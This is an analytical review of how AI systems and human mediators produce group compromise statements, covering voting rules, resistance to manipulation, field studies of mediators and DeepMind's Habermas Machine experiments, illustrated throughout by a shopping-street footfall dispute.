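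Counting people instead of messages gives larger groups more influence, even on factual questions. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) models a mediator who invites two coalitions to merge around a compromise text. The mediator places the compromise at the average of their positions, weighted by number of members, and each member accepts if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo. The model doesn't include whether either position is true. If the shopkeeper speaks only for himself and the cycling group for 40 people, the compromise is about 5.6%. That may be a fair way to share influence over what the street should look like, but having more members doesn't make the group better at counting pedestrians.

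Plain averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the shopkeeper expects the cycling group to report a 5% fall in footfall, he can report a 55% fall and move the average to 30%, the figure he believes. The cycling group could then claim a 20% rise, which would bring the average back to a 17.5% fall.

In practice, lying has drawbacks, such as a damaged reputation. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, model people who want a weighted average of reported opinions to land near their own view but face a penalty that grows with the square of the size of their lie. They prove that the model has one equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. At that equilibrium, everyone who has influence and whose view differs from the resulting average reports a more extreme view than they hold.

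Suppose that each side on the shopping street minds telling a one-point lie half as much as getting a result one point away from its real estimate. The shopkeeper would then report a fall of 42.5%, and the cycling group a rise of 7.5%. The average is still a fall of 17.5%, because the equal exaggerations cancel out, but the two sides now appear to be 50 points apart when they are really 25 apart. If the cycling group cannot lie, perhaps because it has published its own counts, the shopkeeper reports a fall of 38.3%, and the average becomes a fall of 21.7%, which is further from the cycling group's honest estimate.

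Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that people exaggerate most where their influence is greatest relative to what they lose by lying. A caucus could be such a setting, since the other side isn't there to object. A mediator therefore has reason to compare what a party says in private with what it says in the joint session, although confidentiality limits what she can do about a mismatch.

The median resists exaggeration better than the average does. If the mediator treats the counter as a third report, the values are 5%, 12% and 30%, and the median is 12%. If the shopkeeper changes his 30% to 55%, the median stays at 12%, while the average rises from 15.7% to 24%. He can move the median only by reporting less than 12%, which would move it away from his view.

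This protection depends on the third report. With only two reports, 5% and 30%, there is no single middle value, so the mediator needs another way to choose between them. If the counter had broken and read 3%, the median would be the cycling group's 5%. The median also gives no protection against one party flooding the mediator with messages. With eight messages from the shopkeeper, two from the cycling group and one reading from the counter, the median is 30%, which is worse than the average.

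### Why no rule is fully proof against manipulation

Most settlements cover several linked questions, and the median works less well for these. Suppose three people estimate the shop's weekly loss by multiplying the number of lost customers by what each would have spent.

| | Lost customers | Spending per customer | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 100 | £20 | £2,000 |
| Cycling group | 50 | £30 | £1,500 |
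| Council officer | 200 | £5 | £1,000 |
| Median | 100 | £20 | £1,500 |

Each person's figures are consistent, but the medians are not, because 100 customers at £20 would make £2,000. Dietrich and List prove that this is a general problem. When three or more questions constrain each other in this way, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for any consistent set of individual judgments
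- it always produces a consistent result
- it treats all people alike
- when the group splits between two positions, it favours neither of them in advance
- it never lets anyone move an answer towards their own view by misreporting.

One response is to multiply the median estimate of customers by the median estimate of spending. This always gives a consistent answer, here £2,000, and no party can bring either median closer to its own estimate by misreporting that estimate. But a party that cares only about the total can still gain by lying. If the cycling group reports spending of £15 instead of £30, the median spending falls to £15 and the total becomes £1,500, which is what the group wanted.

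Votes on statements have a similar limit. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when people rank three or more options, somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, unless one voter dictates the result or some option can never win. People may not vote this way, since they would need to know roughly how others will vote and care more about the result than about being honest. A mediator can make false rankings harder to use by keeping rankings private until everyone has voted.

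### Giving minorities a veto

Even if everyone is honest, a vote may let a narrow majority impose its wording on everyone else. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticise the Habermas Machine's voting rule for this. They propose a standard called the proportional veto core, under which a group's power to block a statement depends on its size. For example, 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it.

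In their example, a language model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under the Habermas Machine's rule, which treats the 99 similar statements much like one. The proportional veto lets even a small minority block it.

Chooi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find a statement that nearly meets this standard by sampling from a practically endless supply. In tests on simulated preferences, some ordinary voting rules sometimes picked statements that fell far short of it. Language models that wrote the statement directly did well when they were properly tuned to the population in question, but much worse when they were not.

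The veto protects people from statements they dislike, including true ones. On the shopping street, the shopkeeper is half the group and prefers both other drafts to the counter's reading, so he could block it alone.

### Slates instead of a single statement

Another remedy is to ask for several statements instead of one. Fish and colleagues use a language model to write a slate, a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the group and may contradict one another. They call this approach generative social choice because the model both generates the options and helps choose among them.

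For 100 people and five statements, the process works as follows:

1. The model looks for a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate highly, judging each candidate by the least satisfied of its 20 strongest supporters.
2. The model predicts how everyone would rate that statement, and the 20 with the highest predicted ratings are set aside as represented.
3. The process repeats with the remaining 80 people, then 60, until there are five statements.

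If the model's answers are perfect, this process guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Each statement is matched to 20 people, and no group of 20 people has a joint complaint. A group would have one if all its members rated some statement at or above a certain level, but each rated their matched statement below that level. In the earlier example with two people, this standard requires the specific pair of statements.

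Real models make mistakes when they predict people's ratings. In a study of opinions on abortion in the United States, predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The researchers then showed the slate to 100 new people and matched them to its statements in equal groups. 84 of them said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

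That figure somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers matched people with statements they had rated highly. A comparison slate reached 78 with the same kind of matching. A stricter check looked for groups whose members all preferred the same statement from the comparison slate to the ones they were assigned. The largest such group had five members, well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee. However, the researchers tested only a handful of alternative statements.

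Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, extend the guarantee to models that make errors, though it weakens gradually as the errors grow. They also limit the slate's total length and divide that length in proportion to support. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split. Their standard would give the majority view nine tenths of the length.

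Slates help with both risks of rewarding approval. People have less reason to be vague because they no longer need wording that suits their opponents. A view's influence also depends on how many people hold it, not on how much they write about it. Fish and colleagues had the model summarise each person's answers before drafting, partly to reduce any bias towards particular writing styles, though a biased summary would still distort the result.

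A slate can be perfectly faithful to participants' views without being accurate. On the shopping street, a slate of two statements would report both sides' false figures. The guarantee covers only voters' views, so it doesn't require a statement about the counter's reading.

### Building fairness in word by word

When a group needs a single text, a voting rule can only choose among existing drafts, and a biased model may never write a fair one. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, therefore apply fairness rules while the text is being written. They represent each participant with a copy of a language model given that person's opinion, and they treat the probability it assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word) as a measure of how well that token suits the person.

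One version produces a lottery over complete statements. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. If three people want one statement, a fourth wants another, and neither side values the other's statement at all, the majority's statement gets a 75% probability and the fourth person's gets 25%. Blair and Larson prove that no subgroup could use its proportional share of the probability to make one member better off without making another member worse off. The guarantee covers only the statements in the lottery. A group that needs one text also may not want to leave the choice to chance.

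The other version searches for one statement using the Rawlsian rule. It keeps a few promising openings, extends each by several possible tokens, scores the results by how well they suit the least satisfied participant, and drops all but the best. If the search looks only one token ahead and every definite word would upset someone, it may hedge by choosing an empty one. Looking several tokens ahead lets it accept a controversial word if a qualification soon follows, as in "footfall fell by 12%, though some shops lost more".

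In the main experiment, which covered three questions, this search gave much better scores for the least satisfied participant than picking the best of four complete drafts. But the scores came from the same language model probabilities that the search was trying to improve. In a further experiment with another model, picking the best of 50 complete drafts did slightly better than the search on that kind of score, and clearly better when a separate model ranked the statements on each participant's behalf. The probabilities were only weakly related to real people's ratings. Blair and Larson have no fairness guarantee for a single statement.

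The method has no built-in preference for true words either. After "footfall fell by", a model representing the shopkeeper would probably give a high probability to "30%", and one representing the cycling group to "5%". The search might then settle on "12%" because it lies between them, or avoid giving a number. The result would depend on the probabilities the two models assigned, not on the footfall counter's reading.

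## What studies of human mediators show

Researchers have studied human mediators for more than forty years, mostly by recording whether the parties settled and asking how they felt about it. The evidence is therefore much better on agreement than on accuracy.

### The American Bar Association's review

In 2013 the American Bar Association set up a task force to find out which mediator techniques work. Its members gathered 91 articles and reports, and kept 47 studies that linked something a mediator did to how the mediation turned out. Eight of these studies covered similar processes, such as settlement conferences run by judges, instead of or in addition to mediation. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) sorts the mediators' actions into seven categories and the outcomes into three groups: settlement and related results, such as later court filings;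 the parties' relationships and their views of the mediation; and lawyers' views of it.

None of these groups covers whether the terms were based on true facts. Some studies asked people whether they now understood the other side better, which comes close to measuring how faithfully the mediator conveyed that side's position. But someone who heard a softened version of that position may also feel that they understand it better.

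The table shows how often each kind of action had a negative effect, no effect or a positive effect, using counts from Wissler (2018), in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*. It splits two of the seven categories into parts and counts some studies more than once. It leaves out lawyers' views, which few studies examined.

| What the mediator did | Settlement and related results (negative / none / positive) | Parties' views and relationships (negative / none / positive) |
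|---|---|---|
| Pressed or directed the parties | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Offered opinions, suggestions or recommendations | 2 / 21 / 19 | 8 / 12 / 7 |
| Elicited the parties' own solutions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |
| Addressed emotions and relationships | 2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 8 |
| Tried to reduce hostility | 2 / 2 / 2 | not studied |
| Built trust, showed empathy or gave praise | 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 2 |
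| Structured the issues and agenda | 1 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Used other process techniques, such as summarising | 5 / 5 / 5 | 1 / 4 / 5 |
| Held caucuses before the mediation | 1 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 2 |
| Held caucuses during the mediation | 1 / 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 |

No category of mediator action had the same effect in every study. The counts are only a rough guide, because the task force gave every study equal weight regardless of its rigour, as Wissler and Weiner (2017) acknowledge in *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?* A small study may also miss an effect because it has too few cases.

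Pressure includes urging concessions, stressing the consequences of failure and threatening to end the talks. It raised settlement more often than it lowered it, but it rarely improved the parties' views. The one improvement in views came from a simulated quarrel between roommates, with mediators who had about four hours of training. In another study, of many kinds of dispute, pressure was associated with more settlement when the parties were hostile and less when they were not.

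It is often hard to tell whether a mediator's behaviour caused the outcome. Zubek and colleagues observed 73 hearings at two community centres in New York State for *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (1992), and found that parties settled less often when the mediator pressed harder. The researchers suspected that the cause was stubborn parties, who provoke mediators into pressing and also tend not to settle.

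Mediators rarely reduced settlement by offering opinions, but the effect varied from place to place. In a study of four courts, when mediators told the parties what a case was worth, settlement was more likely in one court, less likely in another and no different in the other two. In an earlier study by Wissler, civil cases were more likely to settle when the mediator recommended a particular settlement, but the parties thought the process less fair and felt more pressure to settle.

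The review doesn't distinguish mediators' good forecasts of a verdict from their bad ones, so it can't test Love's worry that parties have too little protection against a mediator's mistaken opinion.

The few studies that examined asking the parties for their own solutions found no negative effects. Private meetings with each party during mediation (caucuses) generally raised settlement rates in labour disputes and made no difference in other disputes. Private meetings before mediation led to more settlements and less conflict afterwards when mediators used them to build trust, but had no effect or made things worse when mediators used them to persuade the parties to accept a proposal.

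### Watching mediators in Maryland

The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) is one of the most detailed studies in the review. It took place in Maryland courts that hear small claims and landlord–tenant disputes. Parties who arrived for trial could first try to settle with a mediator or, in some cases, at a settlement conference run by a lawyer. Researchers sat in on 116 cases with 269 participants and sorted the mediators' remarks into 16 types, such as naming a feeling, asking for a solution or predicting what the court would do. They surveyed participants before and after the session, phoned them about four months later, on average, and checked the court records after a year.

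The parties reached agreement in 57 cases (49%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between cases, agreement was more likely when mediators did more to elicit the parties' own solutions. Time in caucus had no detectable effect on agreement. But people who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to report that the mediator controlled the outcome, pressured them and kept issues from coming out.

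Mediators who offered more opinions and solutions got neither more agreements nor worse ratings on the day. Months later, however, their participants were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say it was working, a difference that exit surveys alone would not have shown.

The link between eliciting solutions and agreement may be partly circular. The coding rules counted summarising agreements the parties had already made, or handing them a written agreement, as eliciting solutions. Mediators can do these things only when a deal is close or complete, so agreement may also have raised the eliciting score.

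The researchers also recorded when a mediator summarised the facts of a case or stated one party's position to the other, but not whether the mediator did so accurately. Participants mostly felt that the mediator had understood them (an average of 4.09 out of 5), but were less sure that the other side now understood them better (3.26). This gap does not show that mediators conveyed views inaccurately, because an opponent may hear an accurate report and ignore it. The researchers could have tested accuracy by asking each party to check how the mediator had stated its position.

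A companion study, *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (Charkoudian, 2016), covered parents in custody disputes. These parents had less choice about taking part than most people who mediate, because Maryland judges must refer contested custody cases to mediation unless there has been abuse (Maryland Judiciary, *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*). Some mediators were more directive, which in this study included agreeing with one parent, criticising one parent and steering the talk towards a solution. Their cases settled about as often as other mediators' cases, but later produced more adversarial motions, in which one parent asks the court to act against the other.

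This is some of the best evidence that a mediator's conduct can do harm that the settlement rate does not reflect. The researchers adjusted for how hostile the parents were and how complex the case was, but they may have missed other differences. Their measure also combined pressure with taking sides, so it is unclear which of the two caused the harm.

### Whether settlements last

A settlement that soon breaks down is worth less than one that holds, so it is useful to check whether settlements last as well as how many are reached. In the small claims study, parties were more likely to return to court within a year to enforce the outcome when they spent more time in caucus, and less likely when the mediator did more eliciting. The phone survey is weaker evidence than the court records because the researchers reached only 114 of the 269 participants (42%), and they were more likely to reach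 people who felt that the mediator had listened to them.

The Maryland researchers also compared mediation with trial. Charkoudian (2016), in *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction*, describes a study in which small claims parties were randomly offered mediation on the day of trial. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, from the same research programme, reports that cases settled through mediation or a settlement conference were less likely to return for enforcement within a year. Random offers make the two groups comparable at the start, but who settles is not random. People who settle may be easier to deal with, and might have paid what they owed after a trial too.

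Evidence on mediation's long-term effects is scarce. The Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* pools results from earlier research and finds small positive average effects on every outcome it examines. It includes 20 results on settlement, but only five on whether parties thought the other side had complied and one on long-term satisfaction.

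How long a settlement lasts is also a poor test of its accuracy. On the shopping street, a settlement based on the false figure of 17.5% could stand for years without anyone going back to court, while one based on the true 12% could collapse within months if the shop changed hands. Court records include only the failures that somebody noticed and thought worth pursuing.

### Rejected offers and trial results

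Trial results provide a more direct check on whether parties judge their cases well. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) studied 2,054 cases in which each side rejected the other's proposal and went on to trial or arbitration. They counted an error when a party did no better than the other side's last proposal. According to a summary by Trueman, a mediator, plaintiffs did worse at trial in almost 60% of cases, at a cost of about $40,000 each time, and defendants did worse in about 25%, at a cost of about $1.1 million. Averaged over all the cases, that is roughly $24,000 per plaintiff and $275,000 per defendant.

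These figures suggest that an accurate forecast from a mediator could be valuable, but they probably overstate how badly the parties judged their cases. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $100,000 and otherwise gets nothing, so the claim is worth $40,000 on average. The defendant offers $30,000, the plaintiff asks for $60,000, and both refuse. Leaving aside legal fees and dislike of risk, both are right to refuse. Yet the plaintiff appears to have made a $30,000 error in the 60% of cases that the defendant wins, and the defendant appears to have made a $40,000 error in the rest. This method would find an error in every such case, even though both sides knew the odds exactly.

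In both the example and the real results, plaintiffs make errors more often, but defendants' errors cost more. The real difference in cost is far larger, which may be due to a few enormous verdicts, bad forecasting by defendants, or both. Trueman adds that some of the lawyers would try the same cases again because they don't define success only by money.

The study also covers only failed negotiations. Parties who misjudge their chances are more likely to end up at trial, so the error rate among those who settle may be lower. Researchers can't check this against verdicts, because settled cases never get one. They could ask retired judges to value settled cases from the files without knowing the settlement, but this would only compare the settlement with what a court would probably do, and courts sometimes get the facts wrong.

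### Field studies since the review

Newer field studies still rely heavily on participants' accounts of the process. *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Mediation Participants Experience in Online Mediation* (McDermott and Obar, 2022) compares ratings of online mediation in 2021 with ratings of in-person mediation in 2000. The commission (EEOC) handles workplace discrimination complaints in the United States. The ratings include the fairness of the procedures, overall fairness and satisfaction with the result. Because the surveys were two decades apart, any difference could reflect changes in the programme or its users as well as the move online.

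*Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* reports that parties were more satisfied with the process when they saw the mediator's conduct as more neutral and symmetrical, but transparency made no clear difference. The sample was small and may not be typical. If the result holds up, satisfaction ratings would give mediators little reason to be open about what they are doing.

Other researchers question whether trial is the right comparison. In *Lawyers' Client-Inclusive Negotiations* (2024–25), Welsh and Shestowsky argue that court mediation has often become an evaluative process in which lawyers do most of the talking and the parties sit in separate rooms. They used survey data from litigants in three state courts, where nearly half of the lawyers' negotiations included the client. Before their cases were resolved, litigants liked mediation about as much as negotiations they could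 attend, and preferred both to negotiations held without them.

This suggests that much of mediation's appeal comes from being present. But respondents gave their preferences in advance, and the survey described mediation in mostly facilitative terms. Welsh and Shestowsky also note that the research they review on party participation lacks data on which style the mediator used, so it cannot separate the benefit of being present from the benefit of a facilitative mediator.

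### Who mediates, and who lets researchers watch

Most of these studies cover people who agreed to mediate, who differ from those who refused. Employers who turned down EEOC mediation told researchers they did so mainly because they believed the complaint had no merit. They also doubted that the agency would rule against them. A larger share of the cases that reach mediation therefore probably involve an employer who sees some risk of losing. In an earlier EEOC evaluation, 91% of the employees who had complained and 96% of the employers said they would use the programme again, but these figures exclude employers who declined mediation.

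Mediators choose when to propose terms, which makes it harder to measure whether proposals lead to settlement. The task force's review includes a study of one mediator who proposed terms in 90% of her employment cases. She made no proposal when she thought the parties would settle without help or were too far apart. Cases with a proposal settled more often, but her choice of cases could explain some of the difference. The same problem would affect any comparison between cases where an AI mediator chose to step in and cases where it did not.

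Confidentiality limits what researchers can see. In the Maryland small claims study, both sides had to consent before anyone could observe, and mediators may behave better with an observer in the room. But researchers can sometimes observe private meetings too. For the Jury Expert's *Civil Case Mediations Observations and Conclusions* (2009), observers followed 29 mediators through every phase of 62 civil mediations. The researchers had predicted that mediators would expect plaintiffs to give more ground, and would therefore press them harder and get larger concessions from them. A mediator who did this could favour defendants for years without changing the settlement rate. To detect it, researchers need to record what each side gave up and what the mediator said to each in private.

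Experiments could solve the selection problem by randomly assigning disputes to mediators who differ in one behavior. Wissler points out that this is difficult with people, because a human mediator can hardly follow a script regardless of what the parties say and still conduct a meaningful mediation. Simulated disputes give researchers more control, but the parties have no real money or relationships at stake. AI mediators make part of this easier, since a researcher can change one instruction, keep the rest the same and run the mediator on hundreds of disputes.

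## Experiments in which AI writes a statement for a group to endorse

Most of the evidence on AI-written group statements comes from DeepMind, which published its first experiments in 2022. They reveal more about endorsement than about accuracy or faithfulness.

### The 2022 system

Bakker and colleagues wanted questions on which well-informed people in Britain might reasonably disagree, such as whether to renationalise the railways. They wrote 152 by hand, had a language model produce thousands more in the same style, and removed any that seemed likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers. Participants worked in groups of four or five. Each typed a short opinion, read several statements the model had written from the group's opinions, and rated each statement from 1 to 7, separately for agreement and quality.

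Statements that scored well on quality became training examples for the model that writes the statements. The agreement ratings trained the reward model, which predicts each person's agreement from that person's own opinion.

In more than 70% of comparisons, people in new groups preferred the finished system's statements to those of the same language model without this training. They preferred the best AI statement to their favourite among the other members' opinions 65% of the time, though nobody had written those opinions to persuade the others. Groups were split over the original proposal about half the time, and in 41% of those cases the system wrote a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

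In one example, which the researchers picked at random from the statements on divisive questions, three people answered whether Britain should lower its speed limits. One said yes, because slower driving would reduce pollution and deaths. Another wanted the police to enforce some of the lower limits better, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, and wanted those limits reduced. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The system wrote, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", and then called for stricter enforcement near schools and for teaching people how driving too fast affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

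The statement answers the question and makes a proposal, so it isn't bland. But two of the three people had asked for at least some lower limits, and nobody had suggested an education campaign. The statement also turns one person's opinion about pollution into a lesson for the public, though nobody had checked the claim. Even if all three rated the statement highly, it would be a poor record of what they had said.

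Bakker and colleagues tested whether the statements depended on the group's own opinions. They had the system write some statements from only three or four of the five opinions, without telling the group. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the result less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the system does use what people write, but the gap is small, probably in part because some of those left out held much the same view as the others. One person's high rating is therefore weak evidence that the statement drew on that person's opinion.

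The researchers also suspected that people might treat good writing as a reason to agree. They warned that if so, confident or authoritative participants could gain more influence over the result.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, which DeepMind introduced in its 2024 *Science* paper, added a round of criticism to this system and replaced the averaging of predicted scores with an election. A full round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

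1. Each member of a small group writes a private opinion with reasons, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. The reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, using that person's opinion.
4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and selects the candidates to show the group.
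5. The participants rank these candidates themselves, and the winner becomes the initial group statement.
6. Each person writes a critique of it. The system uses the opinions, the critiques and the initial statement to write new candidates, and the group votes again.
7. Everyone chooses between the initial winner and the revised one.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If three of five rankings place statement A above statement B, A beats B. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the results form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method gives more weight to the clearer victories.

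Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system, compared the results, and concluded that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The reward model was small and already dated in 2024, but it predicted people's preferences better than a large general-purpose model because it had learned from people doing this exact task. The statements are therefore popular mainly because the reward model is good at predicting which ones people will prefer.

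The predictions of participants' opinions also determine which drafts they see. If the prediction for someone is wrong, the draft that person would have liked best may lose the simulated election, and the person will never know it existed. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so they can correct them.

### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people. According to the *Science* paper, participants in the main comparison preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

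The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show how the system would do against a skilled drafter. Participants still chose their statements more than 40% of the time. The AI also had an advantage because its reward model was trained on thousands of ratings by similar participants, while a human mediator had to guess what people would like. Tessler and colleagues play down the idea of superhuman mediation and see more promise in the system's speed, fairness and ability to handle large groups.

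Length could have given the AI an unfair advantage, since a longer statement can seem more thorough. The researchers controlled for this and found that length alone did not explain why people preferred the AI's statements. Other differences in style could remain, because a language model consistently writes smooth, grammatical prose, while a volunteer with limited time may not.

The rating for bias is harder to interpret. Participants don't see each other's opinions, so they can tell whether a statement is fair to their own view but have little basis for judging whether it is fair to the other four. On the shopping street, the shopkeeper might call a statement unbiased because it mentions his lost trade, without knowing that it omits the cycling group's main concern. The researchers could test this by showing participants all the opinions after they have rated the statement and asking them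 to rate it again.

Participants gave more approval to the statements revised after criticism than to the original versions, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort people had put in.

### Changes of opinion

Agreement among group members also rose by about eight percentage points from before the process to after it, according to the *Science* paper. It did not rise when people only read each other's opinions, so the increase seems to have come from the AI's statements, or from criticising and ranking them.

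To estimate how much weight each statement gave to the majority's and minority's opinions, the researchers used text embeddings, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the initial statements was 0.29, so its influence matched its size. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than its share.

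One likely reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about what is wrong with it. The extra weight this gives their views protects a minority from being left out of the statement. But it can also reward whoever complains most, and embeddings can't show whether a complaint deserved that weight.

Minorities gained influence over the text, but participants' own opinions moved more often towards the majority, and some people in the minority changed sides. This may be because a few concessions made the majority's position easier to accept, or because a statement that begins "We believe" showed people in the minority that they were outnumbered. Either would count as steering, but only the second would be a reason for concern.

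DeepMind repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British population. The main findings held, and on certain topics separate groups shifted in the same direction. The groups may have found the same arguments persuasive, but one system wrote for every group, so a consistent slant in its statements could also have caused the shift. Tessler and colleagues looked for a statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in belief, and report finding none. This is evidence against steering, but only by the kinds of bias the analysis could measure. A stronger test would give the same questions to similar groups with different mediators.

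Even if nothing steered the groups, the shifts would not show that people had moved closer to the truth, because people who share a misunderstanding can also converge.

### What an endorsement leaves out

The Habermas Machine does no fact-checking, and its developers acknowledge in the *Science* paper that it may produce ill-informed statements. The reward model's only inputs are the question, what a person has written and the candidate statement. If five residents all wrongly believe that most customers reach the shopping street by car, the model should predict that all five will endorse a statement that says so, and a more accurate model would predict this with greater confidence.

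The critiques give the group a chance to correct a mistake. One resident might write, "The counter shows a fall of 12%, not 30%." The system could then include the right figure in some of the new candidates. But if the other four have written that trade has collapsed, the reward model will probably predict that they prefer a candidate without that figure. A correction is therefore most likely to be kept when it conflicts least with what the others believe.

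Bakker and colleagues checked statements from the 2022 system by hand and found them broadly accurate. Many of their questions were about what Britain should do, so there were fewer specific figures to get wrong than in a dispute over footfall. They still warned that the system could produce false or misleading statements because they had not trained it for accuracy.

They also warned that someone might later present a statement as unanimous, or use it to justify a decision that the group never supported. For example, a council could quote "We believe that the street needs to change" as its residents' view, when three of the five had only slightly agreed and each had a different change in mind. This would be harder if the council published the ratings and any objections with the statement.

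### Blandness and the size of the group

There is little evidence so far that the Habermas Machine wins approval in small groups by writing vague statements. Participants rated its statements as more informative than those written by the human mediators, and in Dong and colleagues' analysis, the vaguer statements got fewer strong endorsements.

Tessler and colleagues warn that simply expanding the procedure to large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Suppose each person has a 5% chance of objecting to a specific claim, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 77% in a group of five but only 0.6% in a group of 100. A writer who tried to please everyone in a large group would therefore have very few specific claims left. The Habermas Machine doesn't require unanimity, so it would not have to drop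 every claim that someone dislikes.

Large groups also make mistakes harder to notice. A person can compare a statement with five opinions in a couple of minutes, but can't easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes a view that nobody expressed.

Tessler and colleagues propose writing statements for large groups in stages. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system writes a statement for each table, combines these statements in clusters of ten, and then combines the ten resulting statements into one. Residents can inspect the statements at every stage, and no single step has to cover hundreds of opinions.

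A view held by a few people at every table could be lost in the first stage. Suppose one resident in ten wants more seating on the street for people who can't walk far. If each table's statement leaves this out as one person's concern, a request shared by 100 residents never reaches the second stage. One remedy would be to pass on a list of omitted points with each table's statement. Tessler and colleagues say that the staged method still needs testing, and even a table of ten would be twice the size of the largest groups in the 2024 experiments.

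### Objections from Habermas's theory

The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to its designers, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that this misunderstands him. For Habermas, people in a genuine discussion have to be open to agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a position is no longer responding to reasons. But this requirement concerns how people talk and does not make agreement the goal. Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. A debate can go well even if the two sides end in disagreement, as long as they have tested each other's reasons.

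By that standard, Palomo Hernández argues, DeepMind judges its system by the wrong result. The Habermas Machine fails unless it produces an agreed statement, so it cannot identify positions that are irreconcilable. He also objects that the participants never argue with each other. Each of them writes twice and evaluates twice, always alone. The shopkeeper can rank a statement without answering the cycling group's best point. If people change their minds, Palomo Hernández says, it cannot be because they exchanged arguments as equals.

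Others share some of these doubts. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is and what sort of rationality it assumes. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, finds the 2024 study statistically sound, but calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

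People may endorse the same statement without agreeing on what it means. Both sides in the shopping street dispute might endorse "The council should put safety and local trade first", but the shopkeeper expects this to mean removing the lane, and the cycling group expects it to mean keeping it. Neither has persuaded the other of anything, and the dispute will return as soon as the council acts.

Tessler and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they count a fair record of disagreement as a form of common ground. They also describe the system's output as a non-binding proposal that people can criticise or reject. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants said they had influenced the result most of the time and had almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

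This answers the objection that the method always requires a shared position. But it describes what such a system could do more than what the 2024 experiments tested, since the statements in them typically set out shared views in the form "We believe". A system that selects for endorsement will choose a record of disagreement only if it predicts that people would rank that record above a shared position. Researchers could measure how often this happens by adding a fair record of the disagreement to every set of candidates.

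The answer does not address the lack of argument between participants. Agreement did not rise when people read each other's opinions, but they could not ask questions or answer objections, so this result does not show that direct contact adds little. A comparison with five people who talk for 15 minutes would be more informative.

Some of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms are weaker. He describes the system's approach to fairness as utilitarian, but he bases this on the 2022 version, which averaged people's predicted scores. The 2024 version combines rankings. He also objects that an AI and its designers chose the topics, though he grants that other organisers could use the tool with their own questions.

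### Successors

By 2025 DeepMind had not released the Habermas Machine to the public, and Palomo Hernández noted that only its design team had tested it. DeepMind itself ran the repeat with a representative sample, so that wasn't an independent replication. But the questions and data from the experiments are public, so outsiders can reanalyse them.

Several newer projects go further and use AI to stand in for the participants. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write opinions and critiques on behalf of particular people, using data from the same kind of experiment, and concluded that this was feasible. They define a good representative as one that leads to results worth as much to the participants as if the person had taken part, even if its words differ from the person's.

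This sensibly ignores differences in style, but it could also excuse serious errors. Suppose the representative reports that the shopkeeper cares about parking when he really cares about deliveries. If the final statement suits everyone just as well, the representative still meets the definition. The definition measures whether the outcome is as good, which is closer to agreement than to faithfulness.

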